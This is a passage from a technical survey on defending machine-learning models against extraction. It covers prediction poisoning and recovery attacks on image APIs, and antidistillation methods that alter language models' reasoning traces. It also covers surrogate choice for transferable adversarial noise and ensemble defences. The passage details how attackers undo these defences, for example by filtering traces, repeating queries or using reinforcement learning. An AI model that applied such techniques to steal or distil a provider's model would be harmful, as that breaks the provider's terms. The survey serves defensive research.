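| D-DAE recovery | 71.3% | 60.9% | 23.1% | 45.5% | 48.9% |
| Partial Bayes recovery | 71.3% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 55.6% | 33.8% |

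Averaging had little effect on prediction poisoning. It slightly lowered the clone's accuracy on this dataset and raised it by 0.5 to 2.2 points on three others. It helped more against an API that returned only labels, raising accuracy by 2.7 to 5.7 points across the four datasets.

Learned recovery was much more effective. Against prediction poisoning, D-DAE recovered 33% to 83% of the clone's lost accuracy, depending on the dataset. Partial Bayes brought the clone to within one point of its undefended accuracy on all four datasets. The altered answers still contained nearly all the information in the clean ones. A clone trained on recovered answers never takes the harmful steps that the owner calculated on the surrogate, so good transfer does not help the owner against an attacker who uses recovery.

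Partial Bayes is stronger than most real attacks would be. Tang and colleagues let the attacker reproduce the defence exactly, including, for prediction poisoning, the defender's surrogate. They also drew the candidates from near the true clean answers, which a real attacker would not have. An owner who keeps the surrogate secret might be better protected than the table suggests.

The measured strength of ModelGuard-W depends heavily on the assumed attacker. It was by far the best of these defences against a clone trained on the answers as returned, which reached only 32.1% accuracy. D-DAE lowered the clone's accuracy further, but Partial Bayes raised it to 67.7%.

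ModelGuard-S did less damage to an unprepared attacker's clone but remained effective against all the attacks. Even the most successful attack left the clone 15.7 points below its accuracy without the defence on CUB200, 7.8 points below on Caltech256 and 6.2 points below on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only 2.5 points, as expected with so few classes.

Returning only the top label gave similar figures, protecting CUB200 slightly better and the other three models slightly worse. The advantage of ModelGuard-S is that customers still receive probabilities, which they can use, for example, to recognise images unlike any the model was trained on. With a distance limit of up to 0.75, a familiar image still got a higher confidence score than an unfamiliar one at least 80% of the time. With top labels alone, this falls to 50%, no better than chance.

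The order of the list in ModelGuard-S matters because an attacker can repeat queries. Tang and colleagues tried a version that returned the closest entry instead of the first. As the list grew, some images got a different answer the second time, and averaging the two answers reduced the attacker's error on those images by 31% to 46%. Fewer than 5% of the answers changed, too few to noticeably affect the clone.

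All of these clones had the same architecture as the protected model, so the comparison doesn't test transfer between architectures. This limitation matters less for ModelGuard than for prediction poisoning, because neither version of ModelGuard calculates its noise using a network that resembles the clone.

### Recovery and replies in 2025

*BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended learned recovery to *encoders*, models that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. Its attack identifies the type of defence, then applies a network trained to undo it. The largest gain was on MNIST, where the API rounded the numbers and added Gaussian noise, and recovery raised the clone's accuracy from 71.2% to 95.9%. On ImageNette, a small set of photographs, the gains were mostly between 4 and 8 points.

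The attack also helped against defences it had not been trained on. For example, an attack trained only on rounding and a defence that keeps just the largest numbers raised the clone's accuracy on MNIST from 69.4% to 87.0% when the defence was Gaussian noise.

The size of these gains is uncertain. For the same basic attack on MNIST, against an API that kept only the largest numbers, Ren and colleagues report clone accuracies without recovery of 79.7% in one comparison and 57.4% in another, though the two figures should agree. They also didn't test noise calculated on a surrogate, so their experiments don't show how well GRAD² or an optimised matrix would withstand this kind of attack.

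Some defences alter only the answers to suspicious queries. Zhao and colleagues describe one that checks how easily someone could work backwards from an answer, and adds noise when a query looks like part of an attack. An older one, Adaptive Misinformation, gives misleading answers to queries that don't resemble the owner's data. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests on CUB200 with unrelated queries, it outperformed GRAD², raising the clone's error to 64.7%, compared with 57.9% under GRAD². With similar queries on CIFAR-10, the clone's error was only 10.4%, compared with 16.4% under GRAD² and 9.0% with no defence. Partial Bayes recovery against Adaptive Misinformation let the clone reach 71.6% accuracy on CUB200, about the same as without a defence.

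## Does transfer hold for the reasoning traces of language models?

Language models return text rather than the few probabilities a prediction API returns, and many also write out a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step working that precedes the final answer. In *distillation*, an attacker collects these traces and trains a student model to predict them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that tens of thousands of traces can give a student comparable reasoning ability.

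Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones but object to competitors distilling them. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar accusation by OpenAI against DeepSeek from the same month, and notes that DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted earlier allegations. The size of the problem is disputed, and *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models.

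Many providers hide the trace or show only a summary, which also deprives honest users of the reasoning. *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, a trade-press report from AI News, recommends safeguards that make answers less useful for distillation without making the service worse for paying customers. Several research groups have tried to do this by altering the traces. Their papers call the protected model the teacher and the surrogate the proxy.

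Transfer is harder for reasoning traces because the student sees only the tokens the language model picks, not their probabilities. The noise can therefore affect the student only by changing which tokens are picked. The student may also tokenize the same text differently from the surrogate.

### Antidistillation sampling

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token at random. A protected model that assigns probability *p*(*x*) to token *x* normally draws it with a probability proportional to exp(log *p*(*x*)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the exponent to favour tokens that harm a student model.

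They measure the harm on a surrogate with weights θ, which gives token *x* the probability *q*(*x*; θ). Let ℓ(θ) be the surrogate's loss on tasks that the owner wants to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems. One training step of size η on token *x* would move the weights to θ + η∇log *q*(*x*; θ) and change the loss by

Δ(*x*) = ℓ(θ + η∇log *q*(*x*; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

A positive Δ means that learning this token makes the surrogate worse at the tasks. The protected model then draws *x* with a probability proportional to

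exp(log *p*(*x*)/τ + λΔ(*x*))

The strength λ sets how far the model departs from its normal choices, and at λ = 0 nothing changes.

Calculating Δ directly would require a gradient and a full run through the tasks for every token in the vocabulary. For small steps, however,

Δ(*x*)/η ≈ ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log *q*(*x*; θ)

This is the same kind of score that gradient redirection assigns to each class of an image classifier, with ∇ℓ as the target direction. The product can also be read the other way round, as the rate at which log *q*(*x*) changes when the weights move along *g* = ∇ℓ(θ). Savani and colleagues therefore replace Δ with

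Δ̂(*x*) = [log *q*(*x*; θ + ε*g*) − log *q*(*x*; θ)] / ε

The owner calculates *g* once and stores two copies of the surrogate, the original and one that is slightly worse at the tasks. One pass through each copy scores every candidate token, and a token gets a bonus if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. Savani and colleagues set ε to 0.0001. Much smaller values cause rounding errors, and much larger ones make the approximation inaccurate.

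Suppose that the protected model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and that λΔ̂ for these tokens is −0.5, 0.7 and 0. The new probabilities are 0.34, 0.57 and 0.09. The second token is now the most likely, although the protected model alone would sample it only 30% of the time.

### From a Qwen surrogate to a Llama student

Savani and colleagues protected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using Qwen2.5-3B as the surrogate and Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different model family, as the student. They tested the defence on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on the harder MATH dataset.

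Raising the temperature also spoils traces, so it was compared with antidistillation sampling. The temperature had to be raised until the protected model's accuracy fell to 20% before the student did worse than it would have without distillation. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the protected model's accuracy stayed at 70%.

The published samples show what users would see. At a strength that left accuracy at 82.0%, one trace was readable apart from a few stray words. At 70.8% accuracy, the model wrote nonsense about fibre and drinks, declined to help, and then solved the problem correctly. At 28.4%, much of the trace was a jumble of English and Chinese, but it still ended with the right answer.

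Such text might harm any student, even one unlike the surrogate. As a control, Savani and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which preserves the scores' size but destroys their alignment with the surrogate's gradient. They plot the results as a curve but don't give exact values.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the GSM8K test with the same three models. The table shows its results, averaged over three runs. GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of the traces from 1 to 100.

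| Traces | Protected model's accuracy | Fluency | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (temperature 0.9) | 89.4% | 97 | 57.5% |
| High temperature (1.5) | 59.8% | 37 | 56.1% |
| Antidistillation, weakest | 89.2% | 96 | 60.5% |
| Antidistillation, medium | 79.1% | 65 | 50.8% |
| Antidistillation, strongest | 66.3% | 37 | 40.4% |

Traces sampled at high temperature are about as garbled as those from the strongest antidistillation setting, and they contain more wrong answers. Yet the student learned almost normally from the high-temperature traces and did 16 points worse with the antidistillation ones. Bad text alone therefore does not explain the harm, and the effect of the calculated token choices must have transferred from Qwen to Llama.

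However, the student solves 43.5% of the problems without any distillation, so only the strongest setting removes the whole benefit of distillation, and that setting lowers the protected model's score by about 23 points. The weakest setting barely lowers the score but gives no protection.

Dao and colleagues also trained students from other families on the same kind of traces. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, is the same model as the surrogate, so its results show how well the noise works when the student and surrogate share an architecture and starting weights.

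| Protected model's accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7% | 61.0% | 39.1% | 77.7% |
| 84.0% | 55.7% | 38.1% | 75.1% |
| 78.9% | 50.4% | 35.1% | 68.2% |
| 64.8% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 54.3% |

Between the weakest and strongest settings, the Llama student lost 37% of its accuracy, Qwen 30% and Gemma 24%. The noise thus harmed Llama proportionally at least as much as it harmed a copy of the surrogate. This comparison is rough, because the table has no results for undefended traces and the students started from very different levels. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-3B solved 75.1% of GSM8K problems before further training, so it had little to learn from the traces.

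### Rewriting, deleting and retraining

Three later methods try to make traces unhelpful to students but readable for people. Two of them don't use a surrogate at all.

| Method | What it changes | Surrogate | Student families tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PART (2025) | Rewrites the finished trace | None | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 32B |
| TARS (2026) | Deletes sentences from the finished trace | None | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 |
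| Conflict-aware logit adapters (2026) | Shifts the model's token probabilities | Qwen2.5-1.5B, in training only | Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 |

PART, the method of Ding and colleagues, removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from reasoning traces and places each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it. People can still follow the argument, as they do when a lemma comes before its proof, but it is harder for a language model to produce a conclusion before working it out.

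The reason for removing self-talk comes from the training gradient. If a student gives each possible token *i* the probability *pᵢ*, and the correct next token the probability *p*ᵧ, the squared length of the gradient with respect to its output scores is

Σ*pᵢ*² + 1 − 2*p*ᵧ

This is 0 when the student is certain of the correct token and about 1.8 when it gives the correct token a probability of 0.05 and a wrong one 0.95. Ding and colleagues found that students persistently gave self-talk low probabilities, so these words had a large influence on training even though they carry little information.

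A small model with 1.5 billion weights rewrites the reasoning traces without changing the final answers. This adds about 4% to the computation of a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1. Across four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, the average accuracy of students trained on 17,000 examples fell by 6 to 11 points. The largest student, Qwen2.5-32B, dropped from 69.8% to 63.7%. With 114,000 examples, a 7B student still lost 12.5 points, so a larger data set did not overcome the defence.

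These results show that the effect holds across model sizes within one family, but not whether it extends to Llama or Gemma students or how much each of the two changes contributes. Because the method keeps nearly all the information, an attacker might be able to train another model to restore the original order and style.

TARS deletes *thought anchors*, sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, find them from the protected model's attention weights:

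1. They select the attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences instead of spreading their attention widely.
2. They score each sentence by the attention it receives through these heads from sentences further on.
3. They sort the sentences by type. Expressions of doubt come first, then plans, then self-checks, then everything else.
4. They delete up to a set number of sentences in this order, starting with the highest scores within each type. The statement of the problem and the final answer stay.

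This defence transfers only if the student depends on the same sentences as the protected model. Hartman and colleagues tested this by having the protected model and a Llama student score the same MATH traces, each using its own attention heads. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70 before distillation and 0.78 afterwards. The overlap between their five highest-scoring sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.41, where 1 would mean identical lists. Models from different families therefore attend to some of the same sentences even before one learns from the other, much as different image classifiers can share features.

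On MATH, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 1B students fell as more sentences were removed. A Qwen 3 1.7B student of a different protected model, Gemma 3 12B, also did worse. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the model was already very weak. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, TARS did not lower the accuracy of any of the three students. The paper's abstract nevertheless includes MMLU-Pro in its claim of consistent success.

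TARS does not change the final answers, so it cannot lower the protected model's accuracy, but it can still make the reasoning traces useless. On GSM8K, a language model rated clean traces 4.89 out of 5 as examples of good reasoning. The rating fell to 4.68 after up to five deletions, 3.12 after up to ten and 1.73 after up to 15.

An attacker might ask the same question four times and keep the longest trace, hoping to lose fewer sentences. Hartman and colleagues report that this did not help against TARS and sometimes harmed the student further, but it did improve students trained on antidistillation-sampled traces.

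### Conflict-aware logit adapters

Antidistillation sampling runs two copies of the surrogate for every token, which raised the time per batch from 25.8 to 89.2 seconds in Dao and colleagues' tests. Their own method moves this work into training. It keeps the protected model fixed and trains a small added module, an *adapter*, to correct the model's *logits*, the raw scores that become token probabilities. With the adapter, a batch takes 31.5 seconds.

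For each batch of traces, training works as follows:

1. The surrogate's weights take a small temporary step that makes the surrogate worse at predicting the traces.
2. One objective pulls the protected model's probabilities towards those of the worsened surrogate. It considers only the surrogate's 50 likeliest tokens and gives more weight to places where the surrogate is uncertain.
3. A second objective keeps the probabilities close to those of the original model, so that the text stays correct and fluent.
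4. The adapter's weights change, and the surrogate returns to its earlier state.

The two objectives can pull in opposite directions. If *k* is the gradient of the objective that preserves the text and *h* that of the objective that harms students, the adapter follows *k* + *ch*, with

*c* = max(0, 0.5 − *k*·*h*/‖*h*‖²)

If the preserving update already does enough harm, *c* is zero. Otherwise the rule adds just enough of *h* to reach a fixed minimum. After training, the owner can set the strength of the adapter's correction by multiplying it by any number from 0 to 1.

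On GSM8K, the adapter gave a somewhat better trade-off than antidistillation sampling. When the protected model kept about 80% accuracy, the Llama student reached 47.7% with the adapter and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling, and the fluency scores were 88 and 65. At the weakest setting, where the protected model lost no accuracy, the student reached 56.1%, compared with 57.5% on ordinary traces. That difference is within the variation between runs, so a setting that preserved the protected model's accuracy again gave hardly any protection.

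Between the adapter's weakest and strongest settings, the Llama and Gemma students lost 38% and 39% of their accuracy, but Qwen2.5-3B lost only 14%. The surrogate was a smaller Qwen2.5 model, so belonging to the surrogate's family did not make a student more vulnerable. Qwen2.5-3B may have lost less because it was already good at these problems, but antidistillation sampling lowered its accuracy much more than the adapter did.

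Dao and colleagues also tested an attacker who discards the 20% of traces that the untrained student finds least predictable, which requires no knowledge of the surrogate. At the strongest setting, this filtering raised the Llama student's accuracy from 34.2% to 44.6% with the adapter, and from 38.6% to 41.3% with antidistillation sampling. They did not test attackers who paraphrase the traces or use a program to select correct ones.

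### Does the harm last through reinforcement learning?

The experiments above measure the student straight after distillation. A capable attacker would probably then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the student attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the harm from antidistillation sampling persists after this second stage.

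In their main experiment, the protected model was a Qwen2.5-1.5B improved by reinforcement learning (RL), the surrogate Qwen2.5-3B and the student Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used three strengths (λ = 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18), which lowered the protected model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They then repeated the two weaker strengths with a Llama-3.2-3B student and a larger protected model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after RL.

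| Traces used for distillation | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Clean | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low poisoning | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High poisoning | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

Low poisoning lowered the Qwen student's score by 7.3 points after distillation, but had no effect on it after reinforcement learning. Only high poisoning did lasting harm to the student, and it also ruined the protected model's answers. Javaheri and colleagues think the drawbacks of even low poisoning are too great for a real service.

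The student's second stage, reinforcement learning, can undo the harm because it trains on the student's own attempts instead of the poisoned traces. If the poisoning has made correct solutions rarer without eliminating them, this stage can make them common again. Antidistillation sampling does not account for this, since its score predicts the effect of a single training step on the surrogate. The harm can therefore transfer to an unseen student in its first training stage but disappear by the end of the second.

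The Qwen experiment is a weak test of what an attacker gains, though. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on clean traces scored only 0.3 points higher than the one trained without traces, so the defence had little benefit to remove. On Minerva Math, one of the two harder problem sets, clean traces still gave a gain of 2.5 points, and the students trained on traces with low and mild poisoning kept nearly all of it.

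The Llama results contradict the paper's title. With low poisoning, the student's deficit relative to one trained on clean traces grew from 1.4 points before reinforcement learning to 5.6 points after it. With mild poisoning, it grew from 4.5 to 6.5 points. Both poisoned students ended up worse than the one trained without distillation, so stealing the traces left the attacker worse off. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher, but they accept that the defence can sometimes work.

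The two experiments differ in the student's model family and size, the protected model and the training problems, so comparing them cannot establish why the harm lasted in only one. Low accuracy before reinforcement learning does not explain the difference on its own. The highly poisoned Qwen student started at 13.1% and gained 21 points, while the mildly poisoned Llama student started at 14.0% and gained 7.

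A better test would use students that still clearly benefit from clean traces after reinforcement learning. Elsewhere in the same paper, distillation from a 14B model raised the final accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 24.3% to 30.5% and that of a 2B Gemma model from 14.7% to 21.5%. The three Qwen students with results for both stages gained at most 1.3 points. Poisoning the traces for the Llama and Gemma students in several runs each, with random changes of equal size as a control, would show how much of the benefit the defence permanently removes.

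PART, TARS and the adapters need the same test, because their papers measure students' accuracy after distillation alone. Javaheri and colleagues expect a defence to fail if it preserves the information in a trace, since a student needs only an approximate version to start reinforcement learning. They report that the summaries commercial providers show instead of full traces already leak enough for this. They recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many queries instead. This does not depend on transfer, but it is difficult when attackers spread their queries over thousands of accounts.

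## Which surrogate should a defender choose?

A defender cannot change the attacker's model but can choose the surrogate, how to train it and how to search for noise on it. Research on image classifiers suggests three ways to improve on the single surrogate that Yan and colleagues use: training the surrogate differently, searching for noise that still works after small changes, and using several surrogates at once.

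### Accuracy is not enough

More accurate surrogates produced better noise in the AdvProtego tests, but an accurate surrogate can still be a poor choice. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 in different ways and tested noise made with them on four other architectures. The table gives the average success rates for PGD noise of up to 4 brightness steps.

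| Surrogate's training | Untargeted noise | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 57.0% | 24.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 74.2% | 40.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 75.9% | 38.5% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 81.0% | 47.2% |

CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match. Methods like this are popular because they make classifiers more accurate, but those that produced the most accurate surrogates transferred worst.

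Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the differences to two properties of the surrogate. One is how closely its gradient aligns with the attacked model's, as in the work of Demontis and colleagues. The other is smoothness, or how little the gradient changes with the input. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss (the top eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives). CutMix changes the training data and labels, which turns the surrogate's gradient away from a normally trained model's.

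Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty for large gradients of the output scores with respect to the input, which makes the surrogate smoother. SAM looks for weights θ that still give a low loss after the worst small change to them:

minimise over θ the largest *L*(θ′) with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

SAM improved alignment most, so it and Jacobian regularisation complement each other. On ImageNette, SAM alone did worse than Jacobian regularisation, but combining them again did better than using either alone.

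A defender could use SAM to train an extractor without changing the noise generator. SAM calculates two gradients for each update, so training would take roughly twice as long. It is unknown whether the gain would be as large for an extractor, which outputs a sequence.

### Searching for flat noise

The flatness method that Zhang and colleagues presented in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* keeps the surrogate as it is and changes the search for noise. Applied to a trace, it would

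maximise ℓ(*T* + δ) − λ[βΨ₀ + (1 − β)Ψ₁]

Ψ₀ is the largest fall in the loss within a small distance ξ of the noisy trace, and Ψ₁ is ξ times the largest gradient in the same region. β balances the two, and λ sets the weight given to flatness. On images, this clearly improved transfer from a convolutional network to vision transformers.

Flat noise, which stays just as harmful when changed slightly, should also help with power traces because it is more likely to survive the generator's errors and the different position of the attacker's sensor. AdvProtego's accumulation over many recordings may already provide some of this benefit. Comparing noise calculated with and without the flatness terms on the same recordings would show how much those terms add.

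### Surrogates that resist noise

*Adversarial training* makes a model robust by training it on inputs with noise calculated to fool it. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that slightly robust convolutional networks produced the most transferable targeted noise, including noise that fooled transformers. AIAShield's decoy noise for CIFAR-10 had trouble with this kind of transfer.

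Two newer studies have conflicting results on when robust surrogates help. *Defense That Attacks* used small networks as surrogates and tested their noise on larger ones, including convolutional networks and transformers. The table shows the attacked models' remaining accuracy, so lower values mean better transfer.

| Surrogate | Ordinary attacked models | Robust attacked models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
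| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of model, and also when the noise was transferred between convolutional networks and transformers in either direction.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks on a total of 181 models. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist noise. The next table gives the average rise in the attacked models' error, in percentage points.

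| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended, least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Defended, median | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust models. Against ordinary models, *Defense That Attacks* found a small advantage for robust surrogates, while Fenaux and colleagues found that robust surrogates did far worse than undefended ones.

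Differences in the strength of the training and the noise probably explain much of this disagreement. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against changes of only 2 brightness steps, but the noise calculated on them changed pixels by up to 16. Fenaux and colleagues limited the noise to 8 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, the strengths at which RobustBench tests its models. Their defended surrogates were therefore built to resist noise about as strong as the noise used in the study.

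The results of Zhang, Hu and colleagues support this explanation. They found that adversarial training improves transfer when the noise is weak but harms it when the noise is strong. As the noise gets stronger, smoothness improves quickly and then levels off, while alignment with ordinary models keeps falling. Their robust surrogate's advantage on ImageNette also grew with the strength of the transferred noise, from 5 points at 4 steps to 31 at 8 and 38 at 16.

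LGV, one of the nine attacks, continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before calculating the noise. Fenaux and colleagues suspect this extra training removes much of the surrogate's robustness. With LGV, defended surrogates raised the error of undefended CIFAR-10 models by 46 to 90 points, far more than with any other attack.

The least robust of the defended surrogates transferred worst to undefended models on both datasets, though it should have transferred best if slight robustness is best. However, these surrogates came from different research groups and may differ in much more than robustness. Fenaux and colleagues also compared ten defended surrogates across the whole range of robustness and found no consistent link between robustness and transfer, but they tested those only on defended models. Training one architecture at several strengths, and testing its noise at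 several strengths on both defended and undefended models, would settle the question.

### Average or guaranteed protection?

Mercury's extractors were trained on clean traces, so they resemble the ordinary models in these studies. An attacker who adds noise to the training traces may get an extractor more like the robust models. The defender does not know which kind the attacker has.

Fenaux and colleagues treat this kind of choice as a game in which the attacker calculates the noise, whereas here the defender does. The table shows the attacked models' error on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, one of the nine attacks. Without noise, the error was 24.2% for undefended models and 28.3% for defended ones.

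| Noise calculated on | Undefended models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the attacked model is equally likely to be defended or undefended, the undefended surrogate is the better choice, with an average error of 44.1% compared with 35.6% for the defended one. The defended surrogate has the better worst case. The best guarantee comes from choosing between them at random, using the defended surrogate 95% of the time, which gives an expected error of 36.1% whichever kind of model is attacked. If that model is undefended, however, this mix gives a much lower error than the undefended surrogate would.

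A side-channel defender has to make the same decision. If most attackers use ordinary extractors, preparing for a robust one could weaken protection against the ordinary ones.

### MISLEADER

A defender can also use several models at once. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the protected model behind a prediction API with three new models that give similar answers but are harder to copy. It trains each new model against a simulated clone, which serves as the surrogate.

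Let *F* be the protected model, *D* its replacement and *C* the clone. The defender wants to

maximise over *D*: *U*(*F*, *D*) − λ*U*(*C*, *F*)

where *C* is the clone that best imitates *D* on the attacker's queries. *U* measures the agreement between two models on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the defender is willing to give up to hinder the clone. The problem has two levels because every candidate for *D* leads to a different clone, which the defender would have to train before judging the candidate.

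Cheng and colleagues make two substitutions, because they know neither the attacker's clone nor its queries. A simulated clone replaces the real one. Altered copies of the defender's own training images replace the queries, after random cropping, flipping, distortion and changes of colour. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The simulated clone takes several training steps towards *D*'s answers on the altered images.
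2. *D* takes one step that brings it closer to *F* on the original images and moves it away from the simulated clone on the altered ones.

The second step minimises ℓ(*F*, *D*) − λℓ(*C*, *D*). The first loss combines the correct labels with the protected model's probabilities, as in ordinary distillation. The second loss compares the clone with *D*, whereas the original objective compares it with *F*. Training therefore favours a *D* that is hard to imitate, even if the clone still predicts the right class.

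The three replacements are MobileNetV2, DenseNet-121 and a variant of ResNet-18. Each trains separately against a simulated clone of its own architecture, and the API returns the average of the three replacements' probabilities. The table shows the accuracy of the attacker's clone without and with the defence. The protected model was a ResNet-34, and the attackers generated their own query images.

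| Clone trains on | ResNet-18 clone | MobileNetV2 clone | DenseNet-121 clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, probabilities | 87.4% → 40.7% | 75.2% → 39.8% | 73.9% → 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10, top labels | 84.7% → 71.0% | 79.3% → 67.5% | 68.9% → 60.4% |
| CIFAR-100, probabilities | 58.7% → 15.3% | 28.4% → 7.7% | 27.3% → 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, top labels | 72.6% → 55.8% | 62.7% → 46.0% | 63.6% → 45.8% |

For comparison, gradient redirection left CIFAR-10 clones trained on probabilities at 65.8% to 79.3% accuracy. MISLEADER's lead over the best rival was sometimes small. For example, the ACT defence held the MobileNetV2 clone to 40.3%, half a point more than MISLEADER did. Against an attacker who used real images similar to the training data, MISLEADER reduced the clone's accuracy from 85.4% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 28.8% on CIFAR-100.

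Accuracy for customers rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100. Averaging several networks often improves accuracy, but the API has to run three models for every query.

The real clones in the CIFAR tests had the same three convolutional architectures as the simulated ones, so the tests do not show whether the protection transfers to an unfamiliar architecture.

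To support the ensemble, Cheng and colleagues tested each replacement alone against all three clone architectures. The clone was most accurate when its architecture matched the replacement's, and they concluded that mixing architectures makes copying harder. This is plausible, but they did not compare the ensemble with its members under the same conditions, so the benefit of combining them is unknown.

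The result is also surprising because the matching clone had the same architecture as the simulated clone. If training against one architecture gave special protection against it, this clone should have done worst. Either the training protects equally well against other architectures, or the clone gains more from resembling the replacement than it loses to the special protection. Training each replacement against a simulated clone of a different architecture would separate the two effects.

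### A mixed ensemble of extractors

To choose side-channel noise, a defender could train an ensemble of extractors of both Mercury designs and look for noise that causes errors in all of them. This would be simpler than MISLEADER because the protected model stays the same and the generator emits only one pattern.

Nobody appears to have tested this proposal on side-channel traces. The nearest precedents are NeurObfuscator and FriendlyFoe. NeurObfuscator uses several surrogate extractors but adds no noise. Nam and colleagues trained FriendlyFoe against two networks, but not to protect architectures.

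Both Mercury designs assign a probability to the true layer sequence *M*, so their losses are on the same scale. For surrogate *k* and *n* recordings of the protected model, let

*Lₖ*(δ) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *Pₖ*(*M*|*Tᵢ* + δ)

With *K* surrogates, the defender could aim for a high average loss:

maximise over δ: (1/*K*) Σₖ *Lₖ*(δ)

or for the best result against the least affected extractor:

maximise over δ: minₖ *Lₖ*(δ)

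In both cases, AdvProtego's mask and the generator's range would still limit δ. To plant a decoy *M*_w, the defender would replace *M* with *M*_w and minimise the average or largest loss.

The gradient formula gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the surrogates have equally long gradients and the cosine between any two of them is *c*. Noise of a fixed length that points along their average gradient has a cosine of

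√((1 + (*K* − 1)*c*)/*K*)

with each of them. If an unseen extractor's gradient also has a cosine of *c* with each surrogate's, its cosine with the noise is *c* divided by this square root. The table shows the result for *c* = 0.1, as a percentage of the greatest effect that noise of this length could have on each extractor.

| Number of surrogates | Effect on each surrogate | Effect on an unseen extractor |
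|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 74% | 13% |
| 5 | 53% | 19% |
| 10 | 44% | 23% |

The ensemble makes the noise less effective on its own members but more effective on the unseen extractor, because averaging cancels part of what is peculiar to each surrogate and keeps what they share. A defender with one surrogate would need about 3.6 times the noise power to have the same effect on the unseen extractor as a defender with five. Adding surrogates cannot raise this effect above √*c*, or 32%.

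Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, reach compatible conclusions from a more general theory, which they checked with 54 models. They recommend using more surrogates and more diverse ones, and simpler ones if the noise overfits. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that adding variants of one good surrogate can worsen transfer.

The average and worst-case objectives differ when some extractors are harder to mislead than others. Suppose the CNN-RNN-CTC surrogate has a gradient of length 20 and the Transformer one of length 5, the gradients are perpendicular, and both extractors give the true sequence a probability of 0.6. With noise of length 0.5, the average objective raises the CNN-RNN-CTC loss by 9.7 and the Transformer loss by 0.6. The CNN-RNN-CTC extractor then gives the true sequence almost no probability, but the Transformer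 still gives it 0.33 and may well output it. The worst-case objective raises both losses by 2.4, so both probabilities fall to 0.05. This raises the total loss by much less but is more likely to mislead both extractors.

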